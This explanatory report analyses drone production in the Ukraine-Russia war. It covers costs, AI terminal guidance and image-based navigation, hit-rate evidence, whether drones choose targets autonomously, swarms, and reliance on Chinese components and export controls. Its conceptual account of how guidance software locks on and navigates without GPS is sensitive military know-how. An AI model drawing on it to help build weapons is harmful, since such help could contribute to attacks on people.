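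A unit total can hide large differences in cost and capability, as a rough calculation for 2026 shows. Suppose that Ukraine makes 7 million drones, of which 300 a day are long-range types at 35,000 dollars each and the rest are FPVs at 450 dollars. The long-range drones would number about 110,000, or 1.6 percent of the total, but account for 55 percent of the cost. Treating all the rest as FPVs is crude, because they include bombers and reconnaissance drones that cost far more. If Ukraine reached Zelensky's goal of 1,000 long-range drones a day and changed nothing else, its spending on drones would more than double, and it could send over three times as many drones against Russian refineries and factories. The national total would rise by less than 4 percent, which is well within the uncertainty of the 7 million figure.

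## How much AI does a mass-produced drone contain?

A mass-produced drone usually contains very little AI. Terminal guidance on an FPV drone is a small image-recognition program on a cheap circuit board, and some longer-range drones add software for navigating without GPS. Many drones have neither, and Ukraine and Russia do not publish the share that have at least one. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI as improving single functions, such as target recognition or navigation, and typically not handling the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target.

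### How terminal guidance works

On an FPV drone the process goes roughly like this:

1. The camera sends video to the pilot's goggles and to a small onboard computer.
2. On some models, software marks objects in the picture that look like vehicles or people. On simpler ones the pilot has to find the target unaided.
3. The pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the software draws a box around it.
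4. In each new frame, the software looks for the same object near its last position and moves the box.
5. The software measures how far the box is from the point the drone is flying towards, and the flight controller turns or dives to close the gap. This needs no radio link.

Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the fourth step to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years. The step matters because pilots tend to lose the signal close to the target, where the defender has jammers and where hills or trees block the radio signal as the drone descends.

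Trackers differ in how much they recognise. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, follows any moving object that contrasts with its background. According to CSIS's report on Russia, it cannot tell an armoured vehicle from anything else. Such a tracker needs little computing power, but it can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow, because the pixels it was following change. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that his company's main improvement was a tracker that recognises the target, so the drone keeps following it through shadows and tree lines. Recognising a target takes a neural network trained on many labelled pictures.

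The camera limits how far away the software can lock on. Suppose a cheap camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces an image 640 pixels wide. A six-metre vehicle seen from the side would be about 19 pixels long at 100 metres and about four at 500 metres. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, said that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels. Locking on from further away therefore requires a higher-resolution camera or a narrower view, and good cameras, especially thermal ones, are expensive.

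Detection is the weakest step. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that the ministry's Avengers Labs platform, trained on 5 million labelled battlefield frames, finds 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The platform analyses video that drones send back and doesn't steer them. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover about 60 metres in 2.2 seconds, so software on board has to be much faster and run on a much smaller computer. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company, told the same outlet that the company's model identifies Russian vehicles with over 80 percent certainty, but the percentages he demonstrated were the model's confidence in each picture, not how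 often it was right.

### Navigation by pictures of the ground

A drone that cannot receive GPS can estimate its position from its motion sensors, but the error grows with distance. It can correct this error by matching images of the ground. Before launch, the crew loads maps or satellite images of the route. In flight, a camera photographs the ground, and software searches the stored images near the estimated position for the best match. The drone uses the match to update its position and correct its course, then repeats the process.

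If the estimate drifted by, for illustration, 2 percent of the distance flown, a drone with no corrections would be 10 kilometres off course after 500 kilometres. Even occasional matches are worth having, because one every 5 kilometres would keep the drift within about 100 metres, plus any error in the match itself.

The software also needs the drone's height, which determines how large a road or building appears in the picture. This is partly why Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes such systems, told Euromaidan Press that the neural network was "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well". Snow can cause errors in a system whose training pictures had none. Light rain blurred the camera of a D4 attack drone during a test in western Ukraine that the Kyiv Independent watched, sending the drone off course for some 20 minutes before it recovered and found its target.

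### What a person still decides

The Ukrainian defence ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on which target to attack. This is plausible for ordinary terminal guidance, because the drone has nothing to follow until the pilot selects a target. Even a Ukrainian interceptor that automates 95 percent of the work of bringing down a Shahed needs an operator to choose the target and give the order, according to Chomsky in *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs*. In the D4 test, people also chose the target, a car, in advance, and a reconnaissance drone photographed it from every side. The D4 then used those photographs to find the car. If this works in combat, a person could choose a target a hundred kilometres away without a radio link to the attacking drone.

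The most likely exception is Russia's V2U, a small attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. CSIS concludes that it is probably fully autonomous, but the developers and soldiers Euromaidan Press interviewed in spring 2026 said no fully autonomous weapon existed yet. CSIS's best evidence is that the V2Us Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, while those it recovered in October and November had no communication equipment. Nobody can choose a target for a drone without such equipment after launch, so either its software chooses the target or the crew loads a description of the target beforehand.

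CSIS also cites a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly detected vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked. This is weaker evidence because Russia had not yet removed the modems, so an operator could have redirected the drones.

Software that chooses targets would also have to tell whose side people are on. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report on Russia, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian systems could distinguish a tank from a person but could not tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. Most of Ukraine's combat footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, which limits what a model can learn from it.

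### How often the drones hit

In February 2025, Joshi put the hit rate at 15 to 20 percent for an average pilot and over 80 percent with AI guidance (Schneider 2025, *Trump's Pivot to Putin, AGI + The Future of Warfare*). Azhnyuk later told the Kyiv Independent that his modules had raised one brigade's rate from 20 to 80 percent, but he called the results preliminary, and he sells the modules. Summify's automatic summary of a May 2026 interview with him gives 71 percent. If the summary is accurate, the advantage shrank a little as more units used the product, which would be normal.

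Ukraine's strike count allows a rough check of the unguided figure. The country's defence minister counted 819,737 successful strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025, all confirmed on video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's FPV output that year at 4.5 million, which would mean 18 strikes for every 100 drones. That looks close to the rate for Joshi's average pilot, but the 4.5 million is suspiciously close to OSW's projection for drones of every type, so it may include other types. With the roughly 2 million FPVs that OSW projected, the rate would be about 40 percent. Bombers also distort the calculation, since one bomber can return and strike many times. The check therefore rules out very low rates, such as 2 percent, but can't confirm 20 percent.

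The best-controlled evidence is a trial that the ministry and Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, announced in September 2026. LB.ua (2026) reports that the trial was the first on this scale to test every product in the same scenario. Each drone flew two kilometres, locked on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and attacked while the pilot's hands were off the controller. A company passed if it hit the target twice in three attempts, and six of the seven companies passed.

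If a drone hits with probability p, its chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³. At 20 percent this is about one in ten, so six passes out of seven would be nearly impossible. At 80 percent it is about 90 percent, and six or more passes would be the usual result. But if every product hit 60 percent of the time, there would still be a 23 percent chance of at least six passing. The trial is therefore strong evidence that guidance can do far better than 20 percent in such conditions, but only weak evidence that it can reach 80 percent. The trial had no comparison group of pilots flying the same course by hand, and the published rules don't mention jamming.

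Hit rates also change as defences do. An official responsible for AI at Brave1 told Euromaidan Press that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. If so, guidance that kept the rate level would be valuable, even though a year-on-year comparison would show no improvement. Defenders are also adapting to the software. Russia has put tyres and fresh paint on parked aircraft, which may stop a model from recognising them, and by October 2026 LB.ua was discussing dummy targets as a countermeasure.

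### What a hit costs

Guidance electronics add to a drone's price, so a fair comparison of cost per hit has to include them. The prices in this table are illustrative.

| Case | Price of drone | Hits per launch | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot, no AI guidance | $500 | 20% | $2,500 |
| Elite pilot, no AI guidance | $500 | 70% | $714 |
| AI guidance | $600 | 80% | $750 |
| AI guidance, but half the drones never reach the point of locking on | $600 | 40% | $1,500 |

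For an average pilot, guidance that adds $100 to a $500 drone pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 20 to 24 percent. Real modules may cost less. The Kyiv Independent gives about $70 for Azhnyuk's, and UNITED24 Media reports $448 for a complete FPV drone with his company's guidance. At these prices, the case for adding guidance doesn't depend on the 80 percent figure being right.

A guided drone costs slightly more per hit than an unguided one flown by an elite pilot. Its benefit is that it reduces the need for elite pilots, who require long training and whom Russia targets. Joshi says the guided drone requires hardly any training.

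The last row matters because few hit rates are published with a definition. A company could reasonably leave out drones that crashed on the way or whose pilots never found a target, and report only the share that hit after locking on. Terminal guidance doesn't help a drone that fails before that point. If the 80 percent is a rate per lock and half the drones never get that far, the saving falls from 70 percent of the original cost to 40 percent, which is still large.

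### How many drones carry the software

Ukraine's defence ministry wants every drone on the front line to have computer vision and AI. In August 2026 it listed more than 70 AI systems in use, more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones and 46 AI products on the state's online marketplace. These counts don't measure the share of drones that have the software, because one system could be on ten drones or a hundred thousand.

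People close to the work give conflicting accounts of how widely AI is used. The Kyiv Independent called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPVs, mostly in the form of terminal guidance, and Syrskyi said that virtually all of Ukraine's technological weapons had elements of it. In spring 2026, however, a drone developer for the National Guard told Euromaidan Press that both sides had the capability but that it was "not widely employed". Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use to 2025 on FPVs and to 2026 on fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

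Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). If the total number of strikes stayed level, AI guidance accounted for at most a tenth of them in January, even if it accounted for all of them by September. If the total doubled, the maximum for January would be a fifth. So most of the millions of drones Ukraine made in 2025 were probably used without AI guidance, even if some carried a module that the pilot didn't use. The share was clearly much higher by late 2026, but it could have been 20 percent or 80 percent.

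Fibre-optic drones also hold the share down. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they made up 70 percent of the drones in use in the National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. Jamming can't break their link to the pilot, so they have little need for terminal guidance. Latent Space, which interviewed Azhnyuk, puts the cable at $32 a kilometre, so 15 kilometres would cost $480, as much as another drone and nearly seven times as much as Azhnyuk's $70 module. The Guard's choice of cable despite this cost suggests that its units trust a pilot with a clear picture more than they trust the software, at least for now.

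CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has basic AI guidance by default. The simplest version reportedly cost about $300 at first, so AI is evidently no longer limited to expensive drones. But Russia launched only about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, less than 1 percent of the more than 300,000 FPVs it was making in an average month if Ukraine's estimate for the year is right. The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that Russia had also begun serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after its operator selects it. There is no public count of Russian FPVs with similar software. Claims about the share of drones that use AI deserve some suspicion in both countries, since Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones was probably marketing.

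### Chips, components and Russia's applied AI

According to Euromaidan Press, most developers run the software on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer also used by hobbyists, and often add memory. More advanced drones carry a small graphics processor. CSIS lists Nvidia Jetson Orin kits among the parts from a V2U and a Shahed-136, and an older Jetson TX2 from a Russian reconnaissance drone. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available object-detection network, and the Kyiv Independent mentions Ukrainian drones using the later YOLOv8. Developers train the network on large computers and compress it to fit the board. A more powerful board drains the battery faster, adds weight that could have gone to explosives, and is destroyed with the drone.

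A drone's onboard computer has far less computing power than is needed to train a frontier model. Nvidia advertises around 100 trillion operations a second for its middle-range Orin modules. A common estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. One such module would need more than 6,000 years to perform them, and a Raspberry Pi far longer. The comparison is crude, since the two kinds of operation differ in precision and the drone only has to run a small model that someone else has trained. A country can therefore put AI on its drones without being able to train a frontier model.

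Russia's national AI strategy, which the government updated in 2024, names the United States and China as the leaders and concentrates on applying models that others have built. The government aims to expand national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second) by 2030. Using all 0.073 exaflops without interruption, Russia would need almost nine years to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. At 1 exaflop, it would need about eight months. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* also finds that Russia lags in large language models and favours military uses in which massive computing power matters less.

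CSIS describes Russian developers adapting open-weight language models, which anyone can download and modify, for government and military applications. They use Llama and Mistral from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. These models are separate from the small vision networks that steer drones. Civilian work also feeds into the weapons. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that costs about $50,000, described an AI aid called "Ira" that takes over the final approach. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, sells for inspecting pipelines and spotting fires.

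The hardware is mostly foreign. CSIS took Ukrainian military intelligence's database of parts from captured Russian weapons and picked out 705 components from drones that could support AI:

| Component | Number identified | Share from US-based companies |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | About 57% |
| Memory | 122 | About 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | About 38% |

Chinese companies account for less than 9 percent of the total and Swiss ones for over a fifth of the processors. These shares are based on where each company has its headquarters, so a chip from an American company counts as American even if a factory in Asia made it and a Chinese trader sold it to Russia. CSIS identifies China as the main route by which such chips reach Russia. It also counted every processor that could in theory run AI, and many of the 465 may only have stabilised the drone in flight. The figures are good evidence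 that Russia depends on foreign electronics for onboard AI, but they can't show how many of its drones have onboard AI.

### Why true swarms remain rare

In a true swarm, drones coordinate and divide up the work without a person directing each one. Suppose ten drones attack ten vehicles and each picks its target at random. Some will choose the same vehicle, so on average they will attack only six or seven different ones. A swarm that shared information could cover all ten and send another drone wherever the first one missed. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre imagined a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls, which robots might be able to organise though people hardly could.

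Drones usually need radio to share information. Horowitz told Schneider that if drones communicated with each other, an enemy could jam or hack the signal, which would bring back the weakness that autonomy was supposed to remove. He thought armies might prefer one person overseeing perhaps 50 drones that fly the last two kilometres on their own, without communicating with each other. That person could assign each drone a different target before the link failed, which would provide much of a swarm's benefit without its radio traffic. The drones could not adapt afterwards, for example by replacing one that the enemy shot down.

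The V2U may get around the problem by coordinating visually. Some V2Us carry distinctive markings on their wings, and CSIS infers, but can't confirm, that groups of six or seven use their cameras to recognise each other and keep formation. When air defences shoot one down, the others reportedly take evasive action and regroup. Even if CSIS is right, the drones would have to stay within sight of each other, and keeping formation is much simpler than dividing up targets.

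Russia's more ambitious plans have produced little. From 2021 Kronshtadt, a Russian drone company, promoted a large uncrewed aircraft called Grom that would command up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Kronshtadt brought in another manufacturer to develop swarm software in 2023, but Grom was still in development in 2024. CSIS found no public evidence that Russia had fielded such swarms, and the Ukrainian soldiers it consulted hadn't confirmed any. Russia readily tries half-finished weapons in combat, so these swarms probably don't work yet. Bondar is more worried, and in *Inside Russia’s plan to build autonomous drone swarms* considers Russia well on its way to having them.

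Jamming is only part of the explanation. A swarm also needs each drone to find and identify targets reliably, and detection is the step current software does worst. If one drone mistakes a burnt-out truck for a working one, a pilot can notice and choose again, but in an unsupervised swarm that drone could pass the mistake to the rest. Azhnyuk, who hopes full autonomy will eventually multiply Ukraine's FPV force a hundredfold, told the Kyiv Independent that one-off demonstrations were already feasible but that mass deployment was a different challenge.

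## How far does drone production depend on China?

Most of the drones that Ukraine and Russia build contain Chinese parts, so both countries' output depends partly on decisions in Beijing. In 2022 Ukraine imported almost all of its drones. It bought about 530,000 abroad, 97 percent of them from China, according to *Building the Arsenal*, an October 2025 study by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre. By 2024 Ukrainian companies were assembling 95 percent of the drones that the defence ministry supplied to its forces. But in the first five months of that year, 89 percent of Ukraine's imports of drone parts, by value, still came from China.

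### A small drone, part by part

An FPV drone is a fairly simple machine. A battery powers four electric motors, and speed controllers set how fast each one turns, based on signals from the flight controller, a circuit board with a processor and motion sensors. A camera and a transmitter send video to the pilot, a receiver picks up the pilot's commands, and a frame, usually of carbon fibre, holds everything together. On some drones, a reel of optical fibre replaces the radio link.

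Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, interviewed 18 specialists about these parts for the London think tank RUSI. Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues spoke to 21 Ukrainian manufacturers and military workshops in October and November 2025. The table combines both sets of findings with the Snake Island Institute's, all from 2025. Some parts have no published world market share, so their rows give the best available substitute.

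| Part | China's position | Nearest alternative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor magnets | Over 80% of world output, 98% of rare-earth refining | Japanese, European or American magnets, at about ten times the price | Snake Island Institute; Tollast |
| Motors | Nearly all small drone motors until recently | Motor-G in Ukraine, Rotor Lab in Australia | Snake Island Institute; Tollast |
| Battery cells | 85% of world capacity for electric-car batteries | South Korean and Taiwanese cells, in packs at similar prices | Snake Island Institute |
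| Flight controller and speed controllers | The only source of a widely used video chip | Sets that meet US rules, at $180 or more against $70 | Snake Island Institute; Tollast |
| Thermal camera | Over 80% of world germanium, about 90% of thermal cameras sold in Ukraine | European sensors and lenses, which cost much more | Snake Island Institute; Savchii and colleagues |
| Radio | Up to half the components in Ukrainian-made equipment | Components from Taiwan, South Korea and the EU | Savchii and colleagues |
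| Frame | Main source of carbon fibre | Ukrainian frames, with some Taiwanese fibre | Savchii and colleagues |
| Fibre-optic cable | Sells to both Ukraine and Russia | Ukrainian-made reels, with imported fibre | Snake Island Institute; Tollast |

Magnets are the hardest part to replace. A motor turns because the current in its coils pushes against permanent magnets. Neodymium magnets give a strong force for little weight, while ferrite magnets are cheap but far too weak. But drones need very little magnet material. If each drone's four motors contained 30 grams of it, for example, making 7 million drones a year would take 210 tonnes. China made about 300,000 tonnes in 2024, and Tollast expected European factories to make 2,000 tonnes in 2025. If the Chinese magnets in a $450 FPV cost $3, paying ten times as much for magnets would add $27, or 6 percent, to the drone's price.

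Drone makers might survive a magnet embargo, but only if they could get magnets from outside China. Tollast notes that the first European orders will go to the car industry, and a European magnet may still contain metal from a Chinese refinery. Batteries can also depend on Chinese materials. A Samsung cell counts as South Korean, but China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and over 70 percent of the graphite for the cells' anodes, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*.

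The video chip, the AT7456E, overlays speed, altitude and battery charge on the pilot's video. Western and Japanese companies don't make an equivalent because the market is small, and the general-purpose chips that could replace it cost more and are harder to fit. The flight controller's main processor is easier to buy outside China, often from the European company STMicroelectronics. But STMicroelectronics has expanded production in China to keep its costs competitive, so a chip with a European brand may still be made there.

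### How DJI and its suppliers came to dominate

Frank Wang founded DJI in Shenzhen in 2006, and in 2013 the company released the Phantom, a camera drone that a beginner could fly out of the box. Film crews, surveyors, farmers and hobbyists bought many such drones. Hoover Institution's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* explains how this demand lowered costs. The cheapest way to make drone bodies in bulk is injection moulding, which forces hot plastic into a reusable mould, but the mould is expensive. A $100,000 mould adds $100 to the cost of each drone in a run of 1,000 and ten cents in a run of a million. DJI and its Chinese competitor Autel had enough civilian buyers to justify the expense, but American companies that sold small drones to the military did not. Many Ukrainian manufacturers still mould fibreglass, which takes much more labour.

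DJI also had the right suppliers nearby, because a drone uses much the same cameras, sensors, batteries and radios as a smartphone, and China already made these in huge quantities. CEPA, a Washington think tank, attributes China's cost advantage to these linked supply chains and to years of state subsidies. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that anybody might build one motor, but that Chinese manufacturers had spent 30 years getting better at building 10,000 identical ones at a set cost.

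Estimates of the resulting market share range from about 75 to 90 percent, partly because they cover different markets:

- Hoover gives DJI alone 76 percent of the world market for small commercial drones, a figure that the Snake Island Institute dates to March 2021.
- CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* gives DJI 80 percent of the world consumer market and 90 percent of the American commercial market.
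- Tollast estimates that China as a whole supplies about 80 percent of the world market for multirotor drones and their parts.
- DroneXL (2025), a trade news site, cites a figure of nearly 90 percent for China's share of the world commercial market.

### What final assembly hides

A count of finished drones shows which country assembled them, but not where the expensive or scarce parts came from. Counts of components have the same problem. Motor-G's motors are Ukrainian, but the magnets and coil-winding machines largely come from China. Most Ukrainian thermal cameras for FPVs contain Chinese sensors and lenses. Tollast describes Russian manufacturers that advertise their drones as Russian even though the motors carry Chinese brand names.

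Savchii and colleagues estimated how much of each part Ukraine made for itself in late 2025:

| Part | Ukrainian-made share | Share that manufacturers thought possible within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 85% | 100% |
| Control radios | 70% | 100% |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | 100% |
| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | 75% |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | 90% |
| Motors | 12% | 50% |

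The estimates rely on manufacturers' self-reports, but a simple calculation supports the figure for motors. Motor-G was approaching 100,000 motors a month, which is 12.5 percent of the 800,000 needed for the 200,000 FPVs that Ukraine was then making each month. The forecasts in the last column look optimistic because they assume orders and investment that the same manufacturers complained they were not getting.

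The scarcest part limits how many drones a country can make. If each drone needs q units of a part and the country can get s units, it can make at most s / q drones, so the scarcest part is the one with the lowest s / q. At four motors per drone, Motor-G's 100,000 motors a month would be enough for only 25,000 FPVs, however many frames Ukraine had. A drone whose parts are 80 percent Ukrainian might still be impossible to build without Chinese magnets.

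Many drone parts that customs officers record as Polish or Czech very likely came from Chinese factories, so customs data understate Ukraine's dependence on China. In those data, China's direct share of Ukraine's drone-part imports, by value, fell from nearly 90 percent in early 2024 to about 38 percent in the first half of 2025. It was 28 percent in the first eight months of 2026, according to ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026). Defence24 wrongly presents the 38 percent, which covers only direct imports, as the Chinese share of the parts in Ukrainian drones.

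The customs category also appears to exclude most of what goes into a drone. Ukraine imported $135 million of drone parts in 2024 and made 2.2 million drones, or about $60 of imported parts per drone. One Chinese set of flight electronics costs more than that. Many motors, batteries and chips were probably imported under more general headings, and the Snake Island Institute lists lithium-ion cells separately. China's share of the parts imported under other headings could be much higher than 28 percent.

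### China's export controls

DJI suspended direct sales to Ukraine and Russia in April 2022. The Chinese government then tightened its own rules in several steps:

- **June 2023:** it banned exports of long-range drones weighing more than 7 kilograms to both countries.
- **September 2023:** it required licences for drone engines, infrared cameras, targeting lasers, some radio equipment and other items.
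- **September 2024:** it restricted flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras.
- **April 2025:** it required licences for several rare-earth metals and certain neodymium magnets, whatever the destination.
- **October 2025:** it announced much broader rare-earth controls, then suspended them in November for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

China has also restricted exports of germanium, which thermal cameras need for their lenses.

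The September 2024 rules appear to have disrupted Ukraine's supply without stopping it. The Snake Island Institute describes them as effectively cutting off that supply, but 29 of the 30 Ukrainian manufacturers it polled with the country's defence industry council still imported from China. Twelve reported delays and seven mentioned customs or logistical restrictions. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the drone maker Vyriy, said that buying through third countries added only 1 to 2 percent to the price and that delay was the greater problem.

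Some prices rose far more than that. Certain parts for flight controllers had tripled in price by February 2024, and by mid-2025 Chinese suppliers were asking double or more for many items. The controls can't explain all of these increases, because the first came months before China restricted flight controllers, and both armies were buying many more parts. As of October 2026, the restrictions had caused delays and raised costs but had not stopped the trade, according to ABC News.

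The rules also apply to Russia, but it has found them easier to avoid. Chinese companies exported at least $67 million worth of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone makers in 2023 and 2024. Russian companies have also bought Chinese factories. Oleksandr Yakovenko, the founder of the Ukrainian company TAF, was negotiating for the entire output of a plant that made 100,000 motors a month when Russian buyers bought it. Another purchase freed up motors for the Ukrainian company Vyriy, because a Russian customer that bought a Chinese supplier's production lines to move them to Russia no longer needed to order from the supplier.

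Tollast cites a more dramatic comparison, in which China shipped $14.5 million worth of drones directly to Russia over six months, 72 times the value of its direct shipments to Ukraine. He dates this to 2024, but the *New York Times* article he cites appeared in September 2023, so the figures must be older. They also leave out resellers, which supplied most of Ukraine's Chinese drones. Ukraine's prime minister claimed in October 2023 that the country was buying 60 percent of DJI's output, though other accounts apply that share only to DJI's Mavic quadcopters. The ratio therefore reflects which country could buy openly from China and is a poor measure of how many drones each received.

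The clearest American case is Skydio, the largest US drone manufacturer. China sanctioned it in October 2024, and the company had to ration batteries to its customers, including the US military. The April 2025 magnet rules affected far more industries. Waiting for approval could delay a shipment by weeks, car makers slowed production, and some defence contractors reported offers of samarium, another magnet metal, at sixty times its usual price. The US price of infrared camera modules also rose from $400 or $500 to more than $1,500, but American tariffs may explain much of that increase. In April 2025 they raised the total duty on Chinese drones to about 170 percent, enough to multiply an import price by 2.7.

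### Drones without Chinese parts

Ukraine can now make some drones without importing parts from China, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine advances drone production without Chinese components* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report from March. A year earlier, most Ukrainian companies could not make the main circuit boards for small attack drones. Vyriy used to get nearly 90 percent of its components from China, but Babenko told ABC News that 70 to 80 percent were now Ukrainian. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a Ukrainian replacement for the DJI Mavic with a comparable camera and a longer range.

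The label "without Chinese parts" usually covers fewer components than it suggests. Vyriy announced 1,000 FPV drones with Ukrainian frames, motors, radios and thermal cameras, but it still needed Chinese magnets and some Chinese electronics. According to DroneXL (2026), "China-free" mostly describes a gradual move away from Chinese parts, and cost will probably keep Ukraine from mass-producing China-free drones soon.

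Yakovenko estimates that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 percent and cut production by a similar amount. But on a fixed budget, a 60 percent increase in the cost of each drone would reduce output by only 37.5 percent, from 7 million to about 4.4 million. A 60 percent cut, to 2.8 million, would require drones to cost two and a half times as much, or a shortage of Western parts on top of the higher price. Yakovenko may have been assuming a shortage, since Western factories could not quickly supply parts for millions of drones.

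A few individual prices suggest that 60 percent is at least plausible. Replacing a $70 set of Chinese flight electronics with a $180 set that meets American rules would add $110, or 24 percent, to the price of a $450 FPV. The price gap can look much larger for single chips. The Snake Island Institute gives $0.20 to $0.30 for a Chinese power transistor and $1 to $1.50 for a Western one, but it compares a Chinese bulk price with a Western retail price. Even at those prices, switching to Western versions of the 24 transistors in a typical set of four speed controllers would add only about $24 to the drone.

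Ukrainian policy has made it harder to replace Chinese parts with Ukrainian ones. Since 2023 companies have been able to import finished drone components free of VAT and customs duty, but have paid VAT on materials such as motor magnets, so importing a complete Chinese motor can be cheaper than importing what a Ukrainian factory needs to make one. DOT-Chain Defence, the online system through which brigades order drones, also favours Chinese parts because it rewards fast delivery. Savchii and colleagues found that Ukrainian parts makers often can't afford to keep stock, so a drone company with an urgent order buys Chinese parts already available. The Ukrainian parts makers then lack the orders they would need to expand and lower their prices.

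European funding has run into the same difficulty. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026) and Hood's *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* report that Ukraine obtained an exemption from EU procurement rules in August 2026 so that it could buy Chinese components. The EU probably would not have granted the exemption if Ukraine could have met its needs without those components.

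### American bans and rules on origin

The United States first restricted the parts that might leak information. Section 848 of its defence law for 2020 bars the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, data transmission devices, cameras or gimbals (the mounts that steady a camera), or with Chinese ground control systems or operating software. The list omits motors, magnets and battery cells, so a drone could comply with the law and still depend on China, as Skydio's customers discovered. CEPA reports that manufacturers on the Pentagon's approved list were still using Chinese sensors, motors and circuit-board assembly.

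Later rules go further. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must authorise new wireless devices before anyone can sell them in the United States, stopped authorising new foreign-made drones and critical drone parts. Models it had already authorised could remain on sale, and it soon made temporary exceptions, including for drones on the Pentagon's list. According to Defense Daily, the next deadlines are in 2027. On 1 January, the Pentagon's ban on Chinese magnets expands to cover the mining and refining of the metals in them, and on 23 December, federal agencies must stop buying products that contain chips from certain Chinese manufacturers.

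Compliance with such rules can be hard to check. In a 2024 US Commerce Department survey that Tollast cites, 44 percent of companies could not determine whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries. Observers also disagree about how much progress American industry has made. *Mapping America's Domestic Drone Supply Chain* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit objected to a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* analysis of the parts in a military quadcopter because it left out dozens of American component makers. The analysis and the objection could both be right, because dozens of companies can still supply only a small share of the parts.

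Hoover argues that protecting American companies through bans would let them grow and lower their prices, but would weaken their incentive to improve. It adds that Western companies have never won back a market once China dominated it. Restricting DJI's sales also does little for military supply if factories can't get non-Chinese batteries. CEPA cites an estimate that the United States would need at least five years to build enough capacity to meet military demand for one common type of lithium battery.

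### What China's civilian factories could convert

China's commercial lead would help it most with small quadcopters and heavier multirotor drones. Ukraine's R18 bomber, an eight-rotor drone that drops anti-tank grenades, is closely related in design to crop-spraying drones and was in use several years before the 2022 invasion. China had an estimated 251,000 farm drones in 2024, and many of them could carry bombs or supplies after modest changes.

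Assembly could probably expand within a year, as Feldmann and Keselman assume. Ukraine's output grew more than a hundredfold from 2022 to 2023, using imported parts, while Russian missiles were hitting its cities. Established makers of plastic and aluminium goods took on much of the work on frames. Motors took longer. Motor-G spent a year and a half developing its own before it began mass production in December 2024. China's factories already make the motors, so China would not face that delay.

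Civilian drones would still need changes before they were much use in a war. Until users modified the software, DJI's drones limited how high they could fly and broadcast signals that let Russian troops locate Ukrainian pilots. According to one account, there were 40 such modifications in two years. DJI could make these changes much faster because it wrote the software.

Other parts of a weapon are beyond a consumer electronics factory:

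- **Warheads.** One billion FPVs with 1-kilogram warheads would need a million tonnes of them. If half of that weight were explosive, it would be enough to fill more than 70 million standard artillery shells. Even a tenth as many drones would need the explosive for 7 million shells. Feldmann and Keselman's estimate concerns assembly capacity, batteries and electronics, so it does not establish that China could arm the drones.
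- **Hardened radios.** Ordinary hobby drones use a few common frequencies that an enemy can easily jam. Savchii and colleagues found that Ukrainian transmitters for unusual frequencies could cost up to $500, against about $100 for Chinese equivalents.
- **Long-range engines.** A Shahed-type drone needs a piston or jet engine, which a quadcopter factory has no experience of making.

These limits apply to individual factories more than to China as a country. China has a large arms industry that makes explosives and military radios, and Chinese companies already export piston engines for long-range drones. The slowest of these industries would limit China's output, just as the scarcest part limits Ukraine's. Range also matters. Hoover expects a war in the Pacific to require larger drones of a different kind from the FPVs that Ukraine uses in large numbers, and DJI's dominance is much weaker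 evidence of China's ability to build those.

### What the Chinese military has ordered

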